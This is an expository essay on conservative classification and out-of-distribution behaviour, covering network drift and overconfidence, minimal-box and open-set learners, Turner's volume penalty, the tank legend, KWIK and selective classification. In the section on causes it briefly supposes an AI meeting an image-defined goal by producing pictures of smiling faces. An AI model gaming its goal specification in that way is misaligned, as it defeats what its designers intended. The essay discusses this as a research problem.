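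Kang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the size of a network's internal features. Each layer multiplies the features from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and, in most networks, adds constants called biases. Training inputs produce features that lie mostly in the few directions the weights respond to. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers, and later layers shrink them further. The biases stay the same size, so they increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the features near the end of the network were zero, and the results closely matched the optimal constant.

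The networks that predicted a variance gave larger variances as the inputs moved further from the training data. This is expected if outputs drift towards a constant, but not under the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger features and outputs further from the constant than normal digits did. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blur caused the expected drift, but scattered bad pixels made the network predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

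### Choosing a loss that makes the constant cautious

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a classifier abstain. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action, with +1 for choosing the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the system took the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining earns 0, so the system abstains when the network's predictions drift all the way to these constant values. It can still answer on familiar inputs, because a label that is more than 80% likely to be right has a positive expected reward.

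In tests on four image datasets, this system abstained more often as the shift grew. It performed about as well as a standard classifier on familiar images and increasingly outperformed it on shifted ones. But the standard classifier was a weak baseline, because it had been trained only to choose labels and almost never abstained. The researchers also tested a classifier that abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold. They corrected its probabilities using the shifted images themselves, which a real system wouldn't have in advance, so they included it as an upper limit on performance. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

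Whether the drift is cautious depends on the training data as well as the rewards. Suppose 99% of a network's training examples have the label "safe". With cross-entropy, the network drifts toward a constant prediction of 99% "safe", so it becomes confident that unfamiliar inputs are safe. Rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one don't fix this, because always answering "safe" earns 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Abstaining would be the better constant response only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 99.

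### How both results can be true

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs scaled without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly studied natural or moderate shifts in high-dimensional inputs. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs within a fixed distance of the origin. It mainly uses ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every score by 100.

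Suppose a familiar input gives two labels a score gap of 5, or 99.3% confidence. An unfamiliar input of the same size might give a gap of only 0.1, or 52%, because its features shrink as they pass through the network. Multiplying that unfamiliar input by 100 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. The network's output therefore drifts towards a constant when the input changes direction, but its confidence approaches 100% as the input grows.

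Hein and colleagues also measured a small drift towards 10% confidence, the level of a uniform guess among ten classes. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test photographs and 76.4% on those from CIFAR-100. A system that answered whenever its confidence exceeded 70% would still accept many of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, reconcile the results differently. They argue that outputs diverge in networks that predict an unbounded number and lack normalization (layers that rescale the features), whereas softmax outputs can't diverge because probabilities can't exceed 1. But the scores that softmax converts into probabilities can still diverge, and as the gap between them grows, the prediction becomes nearly certain. Rocha and colleagues also warn that drifting towards a constant may be more dangerous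 in some respects than diverging, since people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling prediction than an absurd one.

### Newer architectures

Many current networks use smoother units than ReLU. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, often use GELU units, which behave like ReLU for large positive or negative inputs. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a network of them can grow in both. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and found that its output kept growing roughly linearly on both sides of that range because different units dominated the output on each side. At x = 200, it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. They repeated the test with networks of several sizes, and the outputs of 14 of 15 grew without limit in both directions. The networks were predicting numbers, so the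 test doesn't directly measure classifiers' confidence.

Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a larger effect on behaviour far from the training data. It rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, so multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change its output. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such operation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In their experiments, small networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of small networks with it soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on the training process, because some other settings of the weights fit the data equally well but give unbounded outputs.

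Layer normalization can bound a classifier's scores, which keeps its confidence from approaching 100% in the way Hein and colleagues' theorem describes. The classifier can still be highly confident, because with two classes, a gap of 10 between the scores is enough for 99.995% confidence.

The transformer architecture may also interfere with the shrinking features in Kang and colleagues' explanation. *GEODE* (2026) notes that vision transformers normalise their features just before the final classification layer, so the features have almost the same overall size for every input. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which covered 44 ImageNet models, reports that unfamiliar inputs do not generally have smaller features. It attributes earlier findings of smaller features mostly to simple networks that had trained for unusually long. However, Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small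 networks with and without layer normalisation.

The drift could also occur without any shrinking. If an input's features are perpendicular to all the final layer's weights, only the biases affect the output, however large the features are. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives formal evidence that the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to become perpendicular to those of familiar ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) argues for a related effect in models that predict table entries by taking weighted averages over the training rows. These averaging weights favour similar rows when the new row is close to the training data, but become nearly equal when it is far away, so all distant rows get almost the same internal features.

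None of these effects protects a classifier from a deliberate search for images that fool it. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black image and changed one random pixel at a time, keeping each change that raised the classifier's confidence in a chosen label. People can't recognise the resulting images, but older networks and a vision transformer labelled them with near-certainty. The transformer was the easiest to fool. Retraining the classifiers with an extra label for such images made them only partly resistant.

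## Shrinking the region a classifier will claim

A learner can avoid accepting inputs far from its known examples by fitting the smallest region that contains its positive examples and rejecting everything outside it. In the simplest version, this region is a box. Suppose a pharmacy wants to recognise usable crates of vaccine from two temperature readings, one at the top of each crate and one at the bottom. A crate is usable if both readings are between 2 and 8 °C, but the learner isn't given these limits. It takes a sample of usable crates, finds the lowest and highest readings at each position, and accepts a new crate only if both readings fall within those ranges.

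The learner's box always lies inside the true one, because no usable crate has a reading beyond the true limits. The learner therefore never accepts a spoiled crate. *Notes 7* (Chan, 2021), from a lecture course on learning theory, proves that the box also leaves out few usable crates once the sample is large enough.

The proof uses four strips inside the true box, one along each side, each just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the usable crates. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner's box reaches into all four. Any part of the true box it misses then lies within the strips, which together hold a share of at most ε. A single example misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/4, so m examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). The chance that any of the four strips is empty is at most four times that, which is at most δ once m reaches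 (4/ε) ln(4/δ). Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, give the same argument and add that the strips may overlap.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 80 × ln 80, or 351. With 351 usable crates, we can be 95% confident that the learner misses at most 5% of usable crates. Chan counts positive and negative examples together, in which case the same number bounds the error over all inputs. Each additional measurement adds two strips. With 100 measurements, the number rises to about 33,000, far fewer than the roughly eleven trillion that the convex hull needed at 100 dimensions.

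The guarantee of no false positives depends only on geometry, so it holds for crates from any supplier, even if the distribution shifts, but the 5% figure relies on new crates resembling the old ones. If a new supplier's crates are usable but mostly sit at 7.9 °C, the learner may reject nearly all of them.

Both halves assume that the true concept is a box. In the guessing game with seven numbers, the smallest interval around 3, 5, 13 and 19 also contains 4 and 14, which the person had ruled out. This learner ignores negative examples when it draws its box, but a negative example inside the box would show that the assumption is wrong.

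### When the smallest region is safe

Now suppose a second pharmacy records the average of the two readings and their difference. These two numbers contain the same information, and plotting them turns the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. Among usable crates, the average runs from 2 to 8 and the difference from −6 to 6. With enough examples, the learner accepts almost anything within those ranges, including a spoiled crate at 10 °C on top and 5 °C below, whose average is 7.5 and whose difference is 5. More data doesn't correct this error, because the region the learner accepts grows toward the full rectangle defined by those ranges, and half the area of that rectangle lies outside the true box.

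Letting the learner use boxes at any angle doesn't restore the guarantee. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) cites a theorem on when a learner can avoid false positives entirely. The theorem requires a family of concepts whose VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, is finite. It also requires that whenever some concepts in the family fit the examples, one of them lies inside all the others.

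Upright boxes have a finite VC dimension, and for any set of examples, one upright box lies inside all the others that contain them. Tilted boxes also have a finite VC dimension, but there may be no such smallest box. Three examples at the corners of a triangle fit into a box flush with any one of the triangle's sides, but no single box lies inside all the others, so the learner has to guess the angle. Convex regions do have a smallest member, the convex hull of the examples, but their VC dimension is infinite. If the true concept were a disc and every positive input lay on its rim, the hull of any number of examples would touch the rim only at those examples, and the learner would reject practically every new positive input.

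If the overlap of any two concepts in a family also belongs to the family, as with upright boxes, a learner can take the overlap of all the concepts that contain the positive examples. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) states that this method needs a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension, and that this rate is optimal. Someone still has to choose the family, and for the vaccine crates, the guarantee comes from knowing that each thermometer has its own limits.

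### Balls and open space

One-class methods learn from positive examples alone. Support vector data description fits the smallest ball around them, with centre a and radius R, but lets some examples fall outside at a price. It minimises

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where ξᵢ measures how far example i lies beyond the ball. The constant C sets the price. When k examples are outside, raising R² by one small unit costs one unit and saves C·k, so the ball keeps growing while k exceeds 1/C. With C = 0.1, at most ten examples end up outside, however many there are.

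The smallest ball around the positive examples can contain false positives even when the true concept is a ball. Take two positive examples at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The smallest ball around them is the disc of radius 1, which contains (0, 0.9). But the true concept might be a much larger disc centred at (0, −10) whose edge passes through both examples, and its highest point is at about (0, 0.05). The smallest disc then doesn't lie inside the true one, and (0, 0.9) is a false positive. The smallest ball also depends on units. If an engineer converts one measurement from hours to seconds, its spread grows 3,600-fold and largely determines the ball. A box isn't affected by units, but it is affected by rotation, which doesn't affect a ball.

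Some one-class methods do not even enclose the examples. A linear one-class support vector machine puts a flat boundary on one side of them, so it still accepts half of the whole space, as Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, point out. They call the region far from the known examples "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for any label there. One could treat all labels as equally likely in open space, but a uniform probability can't spread over an infinite region. They therefore work inside a large ball S and define the open space risk of a classifier f as

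R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space within S, and f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies far from the data.

Consider again the classifier that accepts every x above 0.5 after training on examples between 0 and 1. Suppose S runs from −100 to 100, and open space begins 1 unit beyond the examples, below −1 and above 2. The classifier accepts 99.5 units, of which 98 are open space, so its risk is 98.5%. The risk would fall to 40% if the classifier stopped accepting at 3, and to zero if it stopped at 2 or earlier.

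Scheirer and colleagues choose the classifier that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data. Their "1-vs-set machine" adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, then moves both to balance the two terms. In their example, an ordinary boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds but also puts a raccoon, a class absent from the training data, on the dogs' side. The second boundary excludes the raccoon. The accepted slab between the boundaries is much smaller than a half-space but still extends infinitely parallel to them, and the researchers call the method only a step toward a solution.

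A stricter definition counts everything more than a distance r from every training example as open space, so a classifier with zero open-space risk can accept only inputs within r of an example. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes this definition and says the main challenge is to define open space so that the risk can be computed. For deep networks, *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) calls restricting open space directly almost impossible because the space contains so many potential unknowns. Its method instead limits how far known examples may lie from learned reference points that represent what each class excludes.

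*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) defines open space in terms of the network's hidden features. An input lies in open space if it activates a class more weakly than the known examples do, allowing for a margin. This definition is easier to work with, but an image unlike any known example no longer counts as being in open space if it activates the class strongly. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any ray, which suggests that such inputs are easy to find.

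### Turner's volume penalty

Turner's 2018 proposal builds a similar penalty into the training of a classifier that can answer "unknown". In *Open-Category Classification*, he defines V as the share of all possible inputs that the classifier labels as something other than "unknown". Unlike open space risk, V counts the whole claimed region, including the part close to the examples. The classifier then minimises a total loss with three terms, which as a sum is

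L(y, f(x)) + λ₁V̂(f) + λ₂R(θ).

L is the ordinary loss on labelled examples, R penalises the complexity of the weights θ, and V̂ converts V into a penalty of a useful size. The volume term penalises a classifier that claims the whole space, and the complexity term penalises one that claims a contorted region containing only the training examples.

The volume is easy to count for a classifier whose only input is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 255. Suppose it has 100 training examples, all dogs, with brightness from 40 to 59. In the table, V̂ = V, error and volume have equal weight, and complexity is left out.

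| Rule | Dogs missed | Share of inputs claimed | Error plus volume | Error times volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is unknown | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dog from 40 to 59 | 0% | 7.8% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Dog up to 127 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Everything is a dog | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The last column shows the result of multiplying the loss by the volume. A commenter under the post suggested this form, then withdrew it because a classifier could reach zero by calling everything unknown. Every rule that fits the examples perfectly also scores zero, whatever its volume, so the complexity penalty would again decide between them. The commenter also warned against letting small volume offset complexity directly, since that could justify very complicated rules with tiny, odd-shaped regions.

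Adding the terms works in this example, but only with a sensible weight. If λ₁ exceeded 12.8, the penalty for claiming the 20 brightness levels would be larger than the penalty for missing every dog, and "everything is unknown" would again have the lowest total. The sum can also make the classifier ignore outliers. If one more dog appeared at brightness 200, stretching the range to include it would raise V to 63%, while leaving it out would add about 1% in errors. Turner expects the classifier to leave out such a point at first and to expand once enough similar examples accumulate, which he considers desirable.

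A decision tree lets us calculate V exactly. The tree sorts inputs through a series of simple tests and labels each final branch. If a branch requires one pixel to be at most 127 and another at most 63, it contains 128 × 64 = 8,192 of the 65,536 possible pairs of pixel values, or 12.5%. Adding up the branches that aren't labelled "unknown" gives V, and the computation grows with the size of the tree, not with the number of possible inputs.

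Images are much harder. The number of possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 473,000 digits, so any region close to the set of all dog photographs occupies a share indistinguishable from zero. Turner notes that V on its own would be negligible in the loss, and he leaves V̂ unspecified. Taking the logarithm would make tiny shares comparable, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the classifier could again minimise its loss by labelling everything unknown.

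With so many dimensions, the reduction in volume is also a poor guide to how much a restriction matters. Narrowing the accepted range of each of the image's 196,608 colour values by 1% divides the volume of a box by about 10^858, whereas halving the accepted range of the one feature that reveals a hazard divides it by only 2.

### The latent-space approximation

Turner considered several ways to estimate V for a network. Random images would show little beyond whether a class extends indefinitely in some direction. Sampling each layer's activations in turn would give a rough estimate of how often the network outputs each label, but would probably never produce anything like a cat. He thought using a latent space was more promising.

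A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of k numbers, its latent representation, and to reconstruct the image from them. Turner would train one on the training images, then train a second network to classify the k numbers and apply the volume penalty to that second network. To measure volume, he would probe inward from the edges of the latent space along a grid of lines until each probe met a claimed region, as lidar maps a surface, then repeat this from the opposite side.

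Probing only the surface relies on the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. If 10,000 points are scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the one nearest the centre will typically be 0.9905 away from it. An error about the interior would therefore hardly change the total.

But the number of operations grows as k·m·n^(k−1), where n is the number of grid points per dimension and m the number of steps per probe. With k = 20 and n = m = 10, each estimate takes 2 × 10²¹ operations. A smaller k reduces the computation but weakens the argument about the surface, because in ten dimensions the inner 90% of a ball's radius still contains 35% of its volume. Turner acknowledged that the computation grows exponentially and hoped to reduce it at some loss of accuracy.

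The method also depends on the encoder. Turner worried in *Ambiguity Detection* that a latent space would have to represent unseen data adequately, which might bring back the assumption he was trying to avoid. The later post withdraws that objection on the ground that the space would still approximate the relevant volumes, as long as it has enough dimensions to keep unknown inputs away from the known classes. That condition is demanding, because an encoder trained only on dogs and cats may give a fox nearly the same numbers as a dog, and no boundary in the latent space can then separate them.

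As a first experiment, Turner proposed comparing a penalised classifier with an ordinary one on an input space small enough to enumerate. He reported no results, and no one seems to have published a test of his full loss. The closely related *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) applies open space risk to collections of decision trees, but its risk term counts only the claimed space outside the support of the training samples.

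### Is this only a heavier cost on false positives?

Commenters on both Arbital and Turner's first post suggested simply charging more for false positives. Written out in full, the Arbital loss with its 100-to-1 weighting is

100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity).

This changes the classifier where positive and negative examples overlap. If the two labels are equally common, the best classifier accepts an input only when the chance that it is positive exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. The change has no effect where there are no examples, because the error rates come from the training data alone. In the guessing game, "all odd numbers" had a false positive rate of zero, so no weight on that rate would penalize it.

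The objection is closer to right about the form of the penalty. If f(x) is 1 when the classifier claims x, a false positive rate is the average of f(x) over negative inputs, weighted by their probability. Turner's V is the average of f(x) over all inputs, weighted equally. V is therefore the false positive rate the classifier would have if negatives were spread evenly over the input space. A designer could approximate V by generating random inputs, labelling them "unknown" and penalising the classifier for claiming them.

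Hein and colleagues did something close to this when they trained networks on noise, and it barely changed the networks' confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs. Evenly spread negatives are almost all noise, so they give a classifier little information about the boundary between a dog and a fox. The evidence is indirect, because their loss penalised confidence and not claimed volume, but it suggests that even with an accurately computed V, a classifier might still be overconfident about realistic unfamiliar images.

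In the discussion under *Ambiguity Detection*, a commenter proposed choosing the negatives more carefully. If the shaggiest training image shows a dog, the classifier may treat anything shaggy as a dog. The system could generate a much shaggier image and ask people what it shows. It would double the shagginess if they say "dog" and halve it if they don't, until it finds the boundary. Turner had objected earlier in the thread that examples labelled "none of the above" bound a class only in the directions someone thought to include. The shagginess search has the same limit, because someone or something must choose to vary shagginess.

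### A boundary around causes

A narrow region of sensor readings can correspond to many different situations. A classifier that accepts readings between 2 and 8 °C accepts every vaccine crate that produces them, including one with ice packed around its thermometers while the vaccine sits at 20 °C. Narrowing the range can't exclude that crate, because its thermometers might read exactly 5 °C.

Yudkowsky's answer is to draw the boundary around the causes of the sensory data, as with the burritos that look identical in photographs. The iced crate is then far from the examples because its vaccine temperature is different, even though its readings are typical. This matters most for a system that acts, because an AI whose goal is defined as a region of camera images can meet that goal by making pictures of smiling faces. Those images may be closer to the training data than any real face it could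 produce.

A boundary around causes still includes the iced crate if the learner's model has a single variable for crate temperature and always sets it equal to the readings. Several models may also explain the same readings, so the examples alone may not determine what the learner should stay close to.

A strong search may also find the one dangerous item that a tight concept still allows. Arbital suggests defining conservatism, relative to the AI's model and concepts, so that this item counts as exceptional because it is the only accepted one with some special property the search was selecting for. But the page notes that anything an AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it. A rule that rejected everything special might therefore leave the AI with no permitted plans.

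### When people respond to the boundary

How harmful a narrow region is also depends on whether rejected inputs can change. Sharma and Sun study classifiers for people who learn what the classifier accepts and then genuinely improve to qualify. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias et al., 2025) introduced the model. Each rejected person moves to an accepted point if one is within reach, and the classifier makes an error if it labels the person's final point wrongly. When several accepted points are within reach, the model assumes the person picks the one that is worst for the classifier.

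Suppose a job requires a true score of 70 and applicants can raise theirs by up to 5 points through study. If the employer publishes a cutoff of 68, everyone who starts from 63 up to 70 can end up accepted but unqualified. If nobody studied in response, the error would cover only those from 68 up to 70. A cutoff of 73 causes no errors, because applicants between 70 and 73 study and pass, and those who start at 68 become qualified by studying to reach it. At 77 the errors return, because a qualified applicant with 70 can't reach the cutoff. Sharma and Sun describe the advantage of a high cutoff as having no false positives or false negatives, but this requires that qualified applicants can reach it, and their measure leaves out the effort of the extra study.

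They also prove which families of concepts a learner can handle, whatever improvements people are able to make, if it must choose its classifier from the family. One concept that fits the examples must lie inside all the others that fit. Learning without false positives has the same condition, except that here it applies only when the examples include a negative. If a large sample contains no negatives, nearly everyone is qualified, and people whom the classifier accepts don't move.

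Without the restriction to the family, even the list from the guessing game can work. This learner accepts only the exact positive examples in its training data, so it has no false positives. It succeeds if nearly every qualified person can reach one of those examples. Suppose 100 groups cover the qualified population, each containing at least 1% of it, and everyone can reach anyone else in their group. About 760 qualified examples then give a 95% chance of at least one in every group. With many measurements, however, each group may contain only a tiny share of people, and the learner then needs correspondingly more examples.

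The results assume that people actually improve. If they can fake their scores instead, and anyone can imitate anyone, a classifier that accepts even one point lets in every unqualified applicant. The results also assume that everyone labeled good in the training data is qualified. Sharma and Sun treat the case where some labels are wrong, but only for flat boundaries and well-behaved distributions.

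Sharma and Sun also consider learning from a sequence of people, where a majority vote among hypotheses can keep making mistakes indefinitely. For example, an applicant might be able to move to any of ten positions, with each of ten hypotheses rejecting a different one. Nine hypotheses accept each position, so the majority accepts all ten, and the applicant may choose the one that is truly bad. All the hypotheses classify the applicant's starting point the same way, so the standard method eliminates none of them and can make the same mistake every time. Sharma and Sun's version accepts a position only if at least 10/11 of the hypotheses do, and also uses the applicant's possible moves to decide which hypotheses to discard. It makes at most 25 mistakes in this example.

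One learner for noisy labels first estimates a flat boundary and a limit on how far off the boundary's angle could be. It then accepts only the inputs that every boundary within that limit would accept.

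## Answering only when every plausible hypothesis agrees

A learner that accepts only cases inside every remaining boundary rejects all others, including those inside some of the boundaries. A stricter learner requires all the boundaries to agree before it either accepts or rejects a case. Suppose a pharmacy knows that usable crates fall within a single temperature range. It has seen usable crates from 3 to 7 °C and spoiled ones at 0 and 10 °C. Every range that fits these examples includes 5 °C and excludes 12 °C, so the learner can answer for both. Some include 8.5 °C and others don't, so the learner abstains at that temperature and asks someone.

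The version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit every training example. If the true rule is one of the learner's hypotheses, an assumption known as realizability, it always remains in the version space. So when all the hypotheses in the version space agree on an answer, that answer must match the true rule's.

### The tank story

Taylor and colleagues use the tank parable to illustrate inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system asks a person only when its examples don't settle the answer. In the parable, the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious. They discover that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. The network has been sorting the pictures by brightness.

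This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ on the decade, the kind of tank and which pictures were the sunny ones. Taylor and colleagues credit the story to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose 1992 article calls it a legend and contrasts woods containing tanks with empty woods. The most likely origin is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a meeting in Los Angeles in about 1963. A speaker had shown that a network could detect tanks in photographs, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have confirmed his guess. The speaker may have been describing work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, whose group was already studying ways to remove overall brightness from its images.

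The problem is real, though often milder than in the story. Taylor and colleagues report that Tom Dietterich's laboratory trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides, but it learned to use the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2011 test in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on a different collection of photographs. It also argues that modern image networks are unlikely to repeat the tank mistake, partly because engineers randomly brighten and darken the training pictures. The training data then includes bright pictures of American tanks, which rule out brightness as the distinguishing feature. This method only works for properties that an engineer has thought to vary.

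A learner that represents only the type of tank and the weather has 16 possible rules, because each of the four combinations can get either label. Four of those rules fit the training photographs.

| Rule for answering "Soviet" | Soviet tank, sunny (in training) | US tank, cloudy (in training) | US tank, sunny | Soviet tank, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is Soviet | yes | no | no | yes |
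| The day is sunny | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both | yes | no | no | no |
| Either | yes | no | yes | yes |

The learner answers for photographs like those in training and abstains on the other two kinds. Suppose it is shown a US tank in sunshine and a person supplies the label "US". That eliminates "the day is sunny" and "either". The two surviving rules disagree about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, so the learner has to request one more label. "Both" is the conservative concept here, and a learner that adopted it at the start would never have requested a label and would have labelled every Soviet tank on a cloudy day as US.

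The learner can ask these questions only because it already represents the type of tank. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible rule. Such a classifier could automatically become uncertain about a sunny US tank if it had a variable for whether light matters, but they think having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

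Asking about borderline cases isn't enough either. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines an AI that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks and tries to find the exact cutoff by showing a person patterns of random pixels at intermediate light levels. The person, who doesn't know what is going on, says that none of them are tanks, so the AI concludes that the cutoff must be quite bright and ends up refining the wrong concept. The article suggests looking for a second concept instead, for example by blocking the one already learned and checking whether the system can learn a substantially different one from the same data.

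### Knows What It Knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a formal framework for this kind of learning, usually called KWIK. An environment picks a true rule from the learner's set of hypotheses and presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or abstains, and it sees the correct answer only if it abstains.

A KWIK learner must meet two requirements. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives during a run must be within ε of the truth. Second, the number of times it abstains must be bounded, ideally by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Without this bound, a learner could meet the first requirement by always abstaining.

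For a finite set of n deterministic hypotheses with noise-free labels, the learner can keep the version space (the hypotheses consistent with every label so far) and answer only when they all agree. It never errs, because the true rule is always among them. When it abstains, at least two hypotheses disagree about the input, so the correct label eliminates at least one. The true rule is never eliminated, so the learner abstains at most n − 1 times.

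Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present and the peacemaker is not. The owner doesn't know who they are. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs to abstain at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up. The owner can often rule out several pairs in one night. If everyone except Anna comes, a fight breaks out only if Anna is the peacemaker, which is true of nine pairs. If there is no fight, the owner can discard all nine.

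In the original KWIK paper, the environment may choose every input adversarially, and the proof above never uses where the inputs come from. Li and colleagues wanted the framework to cover learners whose own behaviour affects what they meet next. Taylor and colleagues correctly describe KWIK as relaxing the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every input comes from the same distribution regardless of the others. *Open-Category Classification* is mistaken when it criticises KWIK for making this assumption, which it calls unrealistic. Independence matters only when the labels are noisy. For instance, a learner estimating how often a coin lands heads needs each toss to be an independent trial.

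This approach also works for some infinite sets of hypotheses. In another of the paper's examples, an agent travels through a network of roads. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It finds that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1, so a road with [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. It can't work out the cost of a road with [0, 0, 1], so it abstains. With d features and no noise, it abstains at most d times. A learner that guessed that every weight was 1 would estimate that the untried top route costs 14, keep using the middle route, which costs 13, and never discover that the top route costs 12.

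The same reasoning would make the agent certain that a road with features [1000, 0, 0] costs 1,000, even though that road is nothing like any it has travelled. The hypotheses all agree because they are all linear. Requiring unanimity stops a learner from extrapolating far from its data only if its hypotheses include rules that behave differently outside the data than within it.

### The price of never being wrong

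The limit of n − 1 abstentions can be very large. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, discusses a learner that must recognise one secret string of bits. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 candidates. Each time the learner sees a wrong string, it rules out only that string, so it may have to abstain 1,048,575 times. A learner that always answered "no" until corrected would make one mistake and then know the secret.

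Allowing even a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. Balsubramani describes a method that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × n^(1/(k+1)) times, provided it receives the correct label after every input.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum abstentions with a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner answers with the majority whenever at most 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention before the mistake then eliminates more than 1,000 hypotheses, so there are fewer than 1,000 such abstentions. If the majority is wrong, the true rule is among the 1,000 or fewer hypotheses that disagreed, and the learner can require unanimity from then on. This is an excellent tradeoff for a spam filter, but the method doesn't control when the mistake happens, so it doesn't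 meet Taylor and colleagues' zero-mistakes standard.

### How often a unanimous learner answers

In KWIK, a person answers whenever the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a learner that gets one batch of labelled examples and no help afterwards. They prove that no learner that is certain never to err can answer more often than one that answers exactly when all hypotheses in the version space agree. The usual practice is instead to answer when a classifier's confidence is high, but that confidence doesn't show whether another rule that fits the same examples would give a different answer.

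If there are only finitely many hypotheses, say n, they also prove that the learner will answer on most inputs once it has enough examples. This part does require i.i.d. data. The argument resembles the one about strips inside a box. Every surviving hypothesis labels all the training examples correctly, so no training example can lie where the surviving hypotheses disagree. If a given region of disagreement holds more than 5% of inputs, the probability that m random examples all miss it is below 0.95^m. There are at most 2^n possible version spaces, each with its own region of disagreement, so the probability of ending up with a region that holds more than 5% of inputs is at most 2^n × 0.95^m.

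For 100 hypotheses, 1,410 examples bring that chance below 5%. An ordinary learner, which always answers, needs only about 150 examples to get its error rate below 5% with the same confidence. The gap widens as hypotheses are added, because the ordinary requirement grows with the logarithm of their number, while the requirement for perfect learning grows in proportion to the number itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some finite sets of hypotheses, every error-free learner needs that many examples, up to a constant factor.

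With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can drop to zero, even if their boundaries are flat. If all inputs lie on a circle and every training example is a "yes", a straight line can always separate one new point from all the others, so some line that fits the examples rejects it while another accepts it. The learner therefore abstains on every new input, however many examples it has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove coverage guarantees for inputs that instead come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, though the guarantees weaken quickly as dimensions are added.

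The learner can check infinitely many flat boundaries with two tests. It adds the new input to the training data as a "yes" and tests whether any flat boundary still separates the labels, then repeats the test with the input as a "no". If both versions can be separated, the version space contains boundaries that label the input differently, so the learner abstains.

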